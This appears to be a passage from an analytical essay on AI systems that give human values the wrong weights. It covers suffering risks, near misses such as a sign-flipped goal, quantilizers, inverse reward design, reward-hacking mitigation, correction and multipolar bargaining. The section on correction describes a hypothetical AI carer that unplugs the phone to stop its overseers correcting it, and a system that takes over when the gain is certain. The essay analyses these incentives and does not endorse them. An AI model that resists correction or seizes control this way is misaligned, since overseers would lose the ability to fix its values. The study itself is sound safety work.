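| Human suffering | Too low | A happy majority depends on a large, miserable workforce | Harmful | The ratio of happiness to suffering is below people's exchange rate |
| Animal suffering | Too low | Factory farms spread to other planets | Harmful | The animals' misery outweighs the benefit of cheap meat |
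| Suffering of digital minds | Too low | Trillions of conscious programs do painful work | Harmful | The workers vastly outnumber those who benefit |
| Survival | Too high | People live on for centuries in constant pain | Harmful | Their lives have become worse than death |
| Safety | Too high | Everyone lives behind a locked door like Ruth's | Bleak | Little can hurt them, but there is little they can do |
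| Number of lives | Too high | Crowded worlds contain only lives barely worth living | Bleak | The lives have little suffering but little else |
| Punishment | Too high | Courts keep offenders alive to suffer without end | Harmful | Suffering is the aim, and nothing makes up for it |
| Suffering | Too high | The system prevents any minds from existing | Empty | Nobody suffers, and nobody is happy |

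Giving one good the wrong weight usually makes the future bleak because other goods run short, but giving survival too much weight can prolong suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a study of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Those patients were judging the conditions in advance and might have felt differently later. But some people in countries that allow euthanasia choose it, which suggests that certain states are worse than death to the people in them.

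Overvaluing the number of lives is a borderline case, because the system might also create people whose lives are not worth living, which would make the future harmful. The last row is also less peaceful than it looks if people already exist. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) lists the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the dangers of uncontrolled AI.

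Punishment differs from the other components because a system that pursues it causes suffering deliberately. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* points out that such beliefs recur throughout history and may therefore persist. People usually weigh them against mercy and the cost of prisons, and death limits how long an offender can suffer. A system that gave punishment too much weight could remove that limit. Sotala and Gloor describe a civilization that keeps criminals alive indefinitely to torture them.

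Sotala and Gloor also write that a flawed training process might give "disproportionate weight" to some human values, so that realizing those values matters more than avoiding suffering. Their historical example is Victorian London, where opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth worried that it might cause improper sexual dreams. These critics presumably knew that childbirth was painful and thought pain was bad, but they gave propriety more weight. Sotala and Gloor add that small changes to a recipe for utopia could lead to more suffering than a completely alien goal would. The Victorian example makes the mechanism believable, but it doesn't show how often small changes would have that effect.

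People disagree even about how much weight animals' interests should get. People killed about ten billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. A system that learned its weights from this behaviour would correctly learn what people do, but perhaps not what they would endorse after reflection. Leighton and Veldran warn that a system aligned with present values could expand factory farming or lock in present attitudes. A study from the Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance documents systematically leave out animals' interests. The few that mention animals usually treat them as resources or parts of an ecosystem.

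### Tomasik's near misses

Brian Tomasik, who did much to establish the idea of s-risks, argues that an AI that almost shares human values can be more dangerous than one that lacks them entirely. He calls this failure a "near miss" in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. A system that nearly shares human values might create enormous numbers of minds and get something important about them wrong, while a system that only maximizes paperclips has no reason to create minds for their own sake.

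In Tomasik's first example, SignFlip, an AI system has a perfect formula for what humanity values until a cosmic ray reverses its sign. The system then fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, and a more accurate formula makes the result worse. Tomasik presents this as a toy case that he hopes is unrealistic, and notes that error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays.

Human slips also reverse meanings. In 2016, hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A campaign staffer told a colleague that the email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik observes that a reply of gibberish would have been safer.

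In Tomasik's second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask the system for as many happy creatures as possible. Its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills the universe with creatures that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. He expects much less suffering than in SignFlip, because the system isn't optimizing for it.

These examples don't by themselves show that misweighting is dangerous, because SignFlip is a sign error and MisconfiguredMinds involves a wrong concept. A system whose only error is giving too little weight to avoiding suffering will still choose the option with less suffering when all else is equal. It won't seek suffering for its own sake unless it also values punishment. In *Hyperexistential separation*, Yudkowsky argues that a fate worse than death is a narrow target, because it requires a system that singles out particular terrible outcomes.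 He thinks most simple goals would just get everyone killed.

But a misweighted system can do serious harm without aiming at the worst outcome. It only has to choose a future whose ratio of happiness to suffering lies between the two exchange rates. MisconfiguredMinds could easily become an example. The system might understand that many of its creatures are depressed and still make more because it gives too much weight to their number.

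One of Tomasik's everyday examples is closer to misweighting. Anthony, an animal advocate, persuades Briana to care about animals because he wants people to protect them and their environment. Briana concludes that wild animals suffer so much that there should be less wilderness, and campaigns against their habitats. She cares about animals' suffering, as Anthony hoped, but gives it more weight than he does relative to their continued existence, so her mistake, if it is one, leads towards emptiness.

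Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. There would be almost no risk of a near miss without alignment research, because AI systems would pursue something like paperclips, and none with perfect alignment. The risk peaks somewhere between these extremes, so further research could raise or lower it, depending on where we are now. The Center on Long-Term Risk also doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, partly because it could give a cruel person control of a powerful system.

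Misweighting alone can produce such a curve. A system that values neither happiness nor the avoidance of suffering has no reason to create minds for their own sake. Once it learns to value happiness, it creates many. If it hasn't yet learned how much weight to give suffering, suffering may jump. After that, as in the table of weights, each increase in the weight on suffering reduces the amount of suffering.

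Tomasik also makes a rough calculation about sign errors. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Opposing suffering can then remove at most that millionth, while SignFlip would create the maximum. If the chance of SignFlip is more than one in a million, building opposition to suffering into AI systems does more harm than good on average. Reversing a system that values happiness would do less damage, because if happiness is already rare, there is little of it to take away. He calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't commit to its conclusion. It doesn't apply to a system that only gives suffering too little weight, since that error never makes a system seek suffering.

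Tomasik isn't convinced that near misses cause more suffering overall, because his curve ignores every other source of suffering. A near-miss system might share enough of our values to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate them if that were useful. Many near-miss systems might also misunderstand sentience and create much less of it than a fully aligned system would. But outcomes like SignFlip are so terrible that even a small chance of them could outweigh these points. He says he has no firm opinion.

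### Suffering as a by-product

A system that is indifferent to suffering might still have a use for minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be one of the simplest ways to do so. A superintelligent system that built millions of worker robots or programs might therefore give them something like pain, if that were the most efficient way to control them.

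The workers might have no pleasures to make up for their suffering. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships. A system that kept tight control over its workers might need the reactions that negative emotions prompt but have no use for workers who develop on their own.

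An AI with the wrong weights might run detailed simulations of people or of evolution for research, and the simulated creatures might be conscious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a form of digital slavery in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an indifferent system would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit. It would need to find only one use for them, so the overall chance of this happening may be fairly high even if each scenario is unlikely. Natural selection provides some precedent, since it operates without regard for welfare and has produced a vast amount of suffering in wild animals.

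This argument depends on facts that nobody knows. If only an unusual kind of mind can suffer, a system is less likely to create one by accident. If painless workers are just as efficient, the system has no reason to prefer suffering ones. Ben West makes a similar point about people, who he says are "not evil, just lazy". According to Sotala and Gloor, he thinks factory farming persists because it is the cheapest way to produce meat and could end if growing meat from cells became cheaper.

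The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that by-products could also be happy, but argues that more arrangements of matter produce strong suffering than produce something people would value highly. Many people might see little value in a few seconds of bliss in a mind with no life around it, but a few seconds of agony would still seem bad.

Even a system that counts suffering as bad can cause it as a by-product if preventing it takes too long. Sotala and Gloor consider a classical utilitarian system that accepts Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A year spent designing painless robots would then lose about 3 × 10²¹ lives. If one miserable worker cancels out one happy life, the system would accept up to that many miserable workers to avoid the delay. People who gave suffering three times the weight would accept only about a third as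 many. Any number of workers between those two limits would be harmful by the exchange-rate rule.

### Indifference or too little concern

An indifferent system won't give up anything to prevent suffering, while one that gives suffering a low weight will give up a little. Suppose the right weight is 3 and the system uses 0.3. It will sacrifice up to 0.3 units of happiness to prevent one unit of suffering, when it should sacrifice up to 3. So it will prevent suffering when that requires giving up less than 0.3 units of happiness per unit, but allow suffering that would require giving up between 0.3 and 3.

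A system that gives suffering a low weight will also give up the most happiness to prevent the worst suffering. The same system will give up as much as 30 units of happiness to spare a mind 100 units of agony. If preventing agony requires giving up no more happiness than preventing mild discomfort, the system will prevent the agony first. This supports Tomasik's suggestion that a near-miss system might avoid the most extreme suffering.

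A system that values happy lives will probably create many more minds than an indifferent one. Its rivals could also blackmail it by threatening to create suffering, which wouldn't work on a system that doesn't care about suffering.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an indifferent system creates a million minds, half of them miserable and the rest neither happy nor unhappy. A misweighted system creates a billion, of which 1% are miserable and the rest happy. The misweighted system creates 20 times as many miserable minds (10 million compared with 500,000), but also 990 million happy ones. If the lives are equally intense, anyone who thinks fewer than about 104 happy lives can outweigh one miserable life should prefer the misweighted system. If it created only ten million minds in the same proportions, it would cause less misery than the indifferent system, and people could prefer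 it without weighing happiness against suffering.

By most people's values, a system that creates a great deal of happiness seems better if it gives suffering too little weight than if it gives it none, even if it causes more suffering in total. This argument is weaker if the number of minds grows much faster than the priority the system gives to protecting them.

The answer can reverse for someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. Her exchange rate between the two effectively has no upper limit, so she considers any future with suffering harmful. If the indifferent system would create a million minds and the misweighted one would create a billion, she would prefer the indifferent system. She would prefer an empty future to either, and a bleak future without suffering to a utopia that contained any.

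Some people give this priority only to the most extreme suffering. They might prefer a misweighted system whose unhappy minds were mildly depressed to an indifferent system that ran simulations of torture, because they care more about the kind of suffering than the number of miserable minds.

Even a person who gives suffering overriding weight might hesitate to build that view into an AI system. Tomasik points out that a system that cared only about preventing suffering would avoid MisconfiguredMinds, because it would not try to fill the universe with happy creatures. But if the sign of its goal were flipped, it would try to create as much suffering as possible. For that case, he thinks the safest system would value happiness and give suffering no weight, since reversing its goal would only make it prevent happiness.

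## What could limit the damage

Most of the worst outcomes described so far require a system that searches as hard as it can, treats its weighting of human values as certain, and operates without oversight. Any of these conditions could fail to hold. Even a system that meets all of them might leave people well off if what they want takes few resources to provide.

### Searching less hard

Value fragility is the claim that strong optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a future worth little by the right ones. It could apply to any two agents, human or machine, whose values still differ slightly after long reflection. It could also apply in both directions, so people's ideal future may be nearly worthless to an AI system whose ideal future is nearly worthless to them. But the claim can't be true of every pair of values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be fully satisfied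 with a future shaped by an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible.

Carlsmith traces the claim to *extremal Goodhart*, the version of Goodhart's law in which a hard search goes beyond the options on which two objectives agree. The option that scores highest on the wrong objective may then score no better on the right one than an option picked at random. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. It also fits misweighting poorly. However hard a misweighted system searches, the option it ranks highest usually contains a lot of something people value, unlike a random arrangement of matter.

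In everyday work, a system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly wrong ideas of all three, would behave much like a system with the right ideas. Nobody knows how hard it would have to optimize, or in what settings, before the two behaved very differently. An AI built to make paperclips would produce almost nothing that people value even without extreme optimization, but its goal is much further from human values.

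Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a similar example. People who think a good life consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of satisfied preferences both want better physical health. If they had much more power to shape lives, the first group might aim for uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second group might see as a loss.

One way to limit the search is to stop training early. In the experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, training on an imperfect reward often raised the true reward up to a critical point and then lowered it. The paper proposes a stopping rule that provably avoids this drop. The developer must supply a limit on how far the learned reward could be from the true one, measured as an angle like the one between the two sets of weights in Ruth's budget. The guarantee fails if this limit is too low, and training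 stops while it is still improving the true reward if the limit is too high.

A *quantilizer*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search differently. It starts from a base distribution, such as how often human carers choose each arrangement. It ranks the options by its own objective, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability and picks at random from that.

Suppose human carers let people like Ruth walk alone 45% of the time, provide a companion 50% of the time, restrict them to the garden 4% of the time and lock the door 1% of the time. A quantilizer with the carer's faulty weights ranks the garden first, then the locked door, then the companion, then walking alone.

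| Fraction kept (*q*) | Alone | Companion | Garden | Locked door | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies human carers) | 45% | 50% | 4% | 1% | 154 |
| 50% | 0% | 90% | 8% | 2% | 156 |
| 20% | 0% | 75% | 20% | 5% | 151 |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 123 |
| Always takes the top option | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 130 |

A mild search does better than copying human carers, because even the faulty weights correctly rank a companion above walking alone. A harder search does worse. (Keeping 5% is worse than always taking the top option only because the garden happens to be better than the locked door.)

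Quantilizing makes no option more than 1 ÷ *q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The average harm is therefore at most 1 ÷ *q* times what human carers would cause, whatever is wrong with the weights. If *q* is 50%, the chance of a locked door can at most double.

The guarantee is weaker for a system that makes many choices in a row. If it picks from the top 50% of actions ten times, a sequence of actions can become up to 1,024 times as likely as it would be if a person were choosing. A quantilizer also repeats any harm that people already do routinely, such as factory farming, and it will rarely find a plan that no human would have tried. A developer who trusts the weights will see a milder search as a waste, because it produces a worse future by those weights. Only a developer who suspects an error has a reason to hold back, and competitors may not hold back.

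### Doubting the weights

A system that treated its own weights as uncertain might avoid extreme allocations without outside correction. Suppose the family's system assigns a 90% chance to outings counting for nothing and a 10% chance to their counting as much as nursing. The average weights are then 0.95 for nursing and 0.05 for outings. With logarithmic returns, the system spends 5% of the budget on outings, and Ruth is as well off as she would be with the right weights and 57% of the money. If the system were certain that outings counted for nothing, it would spend nothing on them, and the result would be ruinous for Ruth.

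With linear returns, nursing still gets everything despite the same doubt, just as Armstrong's robot never leaves the left-hand square. Armstrong lists other conditions under which one-sided optimization turns out badly. The system may maximize only the most likely reward. It may give the right reward too low a probability, or the right reward may be harder to optimize than the others, so the system optimizes those instead.

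A system also gains little from knowing only that its objective is imperfect. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong imagines a factory that is supposed to make nails but maximizes the number of straight pieces of metal. As the agent running it takes over the world's metal production, it makes more pieces but does worse on the true goal. The same factory would do extremely well on an odd alternative goal, twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. The average of this goal and the number of nails is the number of pieces, so an agent that thought the two goals equally likely would keep making pieces. To improve, it would need to know in which direction its objective was wrong.

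A more cautious system chooses the plan whose lowest score across the plausible weights is highest. Suppose returns are linear and the weight on nursing could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, with outings making up the rest. The system splits the budget evenly, because an even split scores 0.5 whatever the weights are and any other split could score less. If the right weights are 0.6 for nursing and 0.4 for outings, this achieves 83% of the best possible value, compared with 67% for a system that is sure of the swapped weights. But the strangest weighting the system considers can strongly influence its choice. If it includes a view on which outings are harmful, Ruth may get far fewer of them.

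*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues introduced in 2017, combines doubt about the stated reward with caution. The system treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind. It works out which other rewards would fit that evidence, and in a new situation it chooses a plan that does reasonably well under all of them. In the main example, the designers reward a robot for crossing grass and dirt efficiently and never think of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava, but one using inverse reward design goes around it because the reward contains no evidence about whether lava is acceptable.

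Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applied a related idea during training. Her method keeps several estimates of how good each action is and several ratings of it, and gives the action less weight when the estimates or the ratings disagree. She reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods. That figure comes from simple grid worlds with simulated raters.

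Singha assumes that the average size of an error in the reward is limited by how much the estimates and ratings disagree. This assumption fails for a value that nobody has considered. If none of the raters thinks about novelty, they may all agree about a plan that eliminates it, and the system will treat their agreement as a sign that the reward is reliable. Averaging over possible sets of weights also fails, because novelty has a weight of zero in every set. The robot that avoided lava could do so only because it could tell lava from grass. If the carer considers only objectives that describe Ruth's day in terms of safety and comfort, no amount of caution will protect her freedom. Doubt is therefore a much better defence against misweighting, where all the values are on the list, than against omission.

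### Correction along the way

People might notice a missing value later and add it. The theorems about neglected values apply when people set the objective once and then leave the robot alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse a version in which a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can give the robot a new proxy or switch it off.

If nothing is known about the robot except that it raises the proxy, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee, because it might destroy a great deal of something the proxy ignores for a tiny gain in something the proxy counts. The analysis therefore assumes that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never changes the world more than its gain requires. Whatever it takes from the neglected attributes goes into the ones the proxy counts.

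They then define the *sensitivity* of each attribute, where *U* is true utility and *C* is the function that sets the physical limits:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U* ÷ ∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C* ÷ ∂*s*ᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much true utility rises per unit of the resource limit used when that attribute increases slightly. If the proxy counts only the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as the person does, then every efficient gain on the proxy close enough to the starting point is also a gain in true utility, because the robot is moving resources from where they matter less to where they matter more. Further away, other attributes may have become more sensitive, so the person has to check again and update the proxy.

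Suppose the family's system can count only one good at a time. Returns are logarithmic, and the budget starts out evenly split. Nursing has a sensitivity of 1.2 and outings 0.8, so the family tells the system to count nursing. Ruth's life improves until nursing gets 60% of the money. At that point the two sensitivities are equal, and the family should switch the system off. If the system moves 20% of the budget to nursing before anyone checks, Ruth is slightly worse off than at the start. If nobody ever checks, she ends up with no outings.

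The guarantee therefore requires a lot of both people and the robot. People have to see everything they care about, including what they left out of the proxy, and know which attributes currently matter most. The robot has to avoid waste, change the world slowly enough for people to react, and not interfere with their ability to change its objective. Even then, the result guarantees only an improvement. To guarantee the best possible outcome, the robot must also be able to hold every uncounted attribute fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both requirements would be hard to meet in practice.

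A system that is sure of its weights has a reason to interfere with attempts to correct it. Ruth's carer scores the garden at 940 and the companion at 880. If he expects her family to insist on a companion the next time they phone, then by his weights the call will lower the score by 60 points, and unplugging the phone is the better choice.

Doubt about his weights gives the carer a reason to ask. Suppose he thinks the garden is equally likely to be 10 points better or 10 points worse than the companion by the right weights, and that the family knows which. On average, he gains nothing by going ahead without asking, but 5 points by asking and following the answer. The same reasoning applies in the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues analysed in 2017. But each answer makes the carer more certain, and once he is sure of his weights, he expects to gain nothing from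 asking, even if they are still wrong.

How strongly a system is motivated to resist depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the family runs the budget correctly, and a system with the swapped weights judges the result. With square-root returns, the budget is already 92% as good as it could be by the system's standards, so the system has little to gain from taking over, and a modest risk of failure may deter it. With linear returns, the figure is only 67%. But if taking over were certain to succeed and had no drawbacks, even a 1% gain would be a reason to do it.

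### Several powers with different errors

It's hard to justify the common feeling that several powerful systems are safer than one, even if none of them has the right values. Suppose one system's goal is to make paperclips, another's is to make staples and a third's is to make drawing pins. If they divide the universe between them, the result is no better for people than a universe of paperclips. If they instead bargain and agree on a combined objective, they may pursue it as hard as any one of them would have pursued its own.

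Misweighted powers are more promising, because each produces something that people want. Suppose two systems each control half of Ruth's budget, and one values only nursing while the other values only outings. Together they split the money evenly between the two, which wastes only about 2% of it if returns are logarithmic. But if each system looked after a different person, each person would get only nursing or only outings, and both would be ruined. Several powers can therefore correct each other's errors only if the same people can benefit from what all of them produce.

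For several AI systems to limit the damage, their errors also have to differ. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models had more similar utilities, even across developers, so several systems might neglect the same thing.

Having several powers could help in other ways. A group of minds is less likely than a single mind to overlook something important. Powers that need each other's cooperation also have a reason to reward considerate behaviour. Today, laws and customs usually protect the home and savings even of someone whose values nobody else shares. The same protection might extend to people in a world run by AI systems. Even now, though, it doesn't extend to everyone, as the treatment of farmed animals shows.

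Differences between people provide a rough test of value fragility. If slightly wrong values always led to worthless futures, most people would be as dangerous to each other as a paperclip maximizer. Carlsmith extends this reasoning until each person can trust only her present self, since any change to her values would make the future worthless. He rejects this conclusion and thinks many people would create far better futures than a paperclip maximizer if they had as much power. He suggests that how well one person's values would serve another could give clues about AI systems.

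Powers with different values can also trade. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking the world is better or their moral obligations are better satisfied. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a majority who would be content with a common-sense utopia and a minority of utilitarians. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups could also share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

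Advanced AI could make such deals easier by finding them and by enforcing contracts between parties that don't trust each other. But Forethought expects much smaller gains from trade between parties that think value grows in proportion to resources. They rarely agree on a shared use of resources, because each wants to devote everything to its own very specific ideal. Similar values can also make trade harder. For example, two people who care most about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

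A misweighted system gives weight to the same goods as people do, which can make compromise harder. Suppose people give two goods weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the system has the reverse, and returns to spending are linear. The two scores then add up to 1 however the budget is divided, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. With square-root returns, however, an even split gives each side 98% of its highest possible score.

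Returns also affect whether the powers would rather fight than share. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) suggests that powers with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. An evenly matched fight gives each power a 50% chance of controlling all the resources. With square-root returns, half the resources are worth 71% as much as all of them, so sharing is better than fighting. With linear returns, half the resources are worth 50% as much, so the only benefit of sharing is avoiding the losses from a fight.

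Bargaining also makes threats possible. A system that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does care gave up resources. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes matter much more than good ones, most of the future's value could be lost even if only a small share of resources goes to carrying out threats. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, and so might lose much of what they have. A majority could also ban things that only a minority values, which would rule out trading for them.

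The essay is still fairly optimistic compared with its predecessor. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, the arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

### When a small weight is enough

If people need few resources to satisfy their values, they may do well even under a single AI system that cares very little about them. Forethought points out that, on many moral views, a small fraction of the universe's resources would be enough for a nearly ideal future.

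Suppose a system controls 10²² stars and has a main goal of its own, but also cares slightly about human flourishing. It values making people as well off as possible a millionth as much as devoting every star to its main goal. If a goal is *saturating*, *x* stars achieve *x* ÷ (1 + *x*) of what is possible, so one star achieves half and 99 stars achieve 99%. If a goal is *linear*, its value is proportional to the number of stars devoted to it.

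| System's main goal | Human flourishing | Stars the system gives to people |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Saturating | About 100 million |
| Saturating | Saturating | About 10¹⁹ |
| Saturating | Linear | Nearly all |
| Linear | Linear | None |

In the first row, the system gives up one part in 10¹⁴ of its stars, and people get almost everything they could want. A weight far smaller than a millionth would still be enough. With a weight of one part in 10¹⁸, people would get 99 stars and 99% of the possible value.

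The last row is the standard reply to this argument. If returns are linear for both goals, the system spends everything on the one with the greater weight, as in Ruth's budget. People would then get nothing, even if the system cared about them 99% as much as about its main goal.

The shape of the returns can therefore matter much more than the weights. Carlsmith mentions the hope that people's selfish wants will eventually saturate and leave more impartial values to decide how they use their remaining resources. He asks whether an AI system's values could saturate too. The second and third rows suggest that this would help people a great deal, but only if all of the system's other goals saturated. If it had twenty saturating goals and one linear goal, nearly all the stars would probably go to the linear one.

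The same problem affects the timing of agreements. Forethought suggests that many people would now be content with goods that quickly become less valuable to them as they get more. Once people are very rich, those wants are already met, and they may value each further gain almost as much as the last. A bargain that almost everyone would be happy with today might therefore satisfy very few people later.

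Leaving people alone may also have drawbacks for a system beyond the loss of the stars they use. For example, they might build a rival system or object to what the first one is doing. To be kind, a system also has to work out what people want, and its own weighting of values may influence its answer, so Ruth's carer would give everyone a garden but keep them locked inside.

A small share can be enough for people without making the whole future good. If human flourishing has linear value, the 100 million stars in the first row provide only one part in 10¹⁴ of the value that was possible. The system may also cause suffering elsewhere in pursuit of its main goal. If it filled one in a million of the remaining stars with miserable workers, they would occupy 10¹⁶ stars, compared with only 100 million for happy people.
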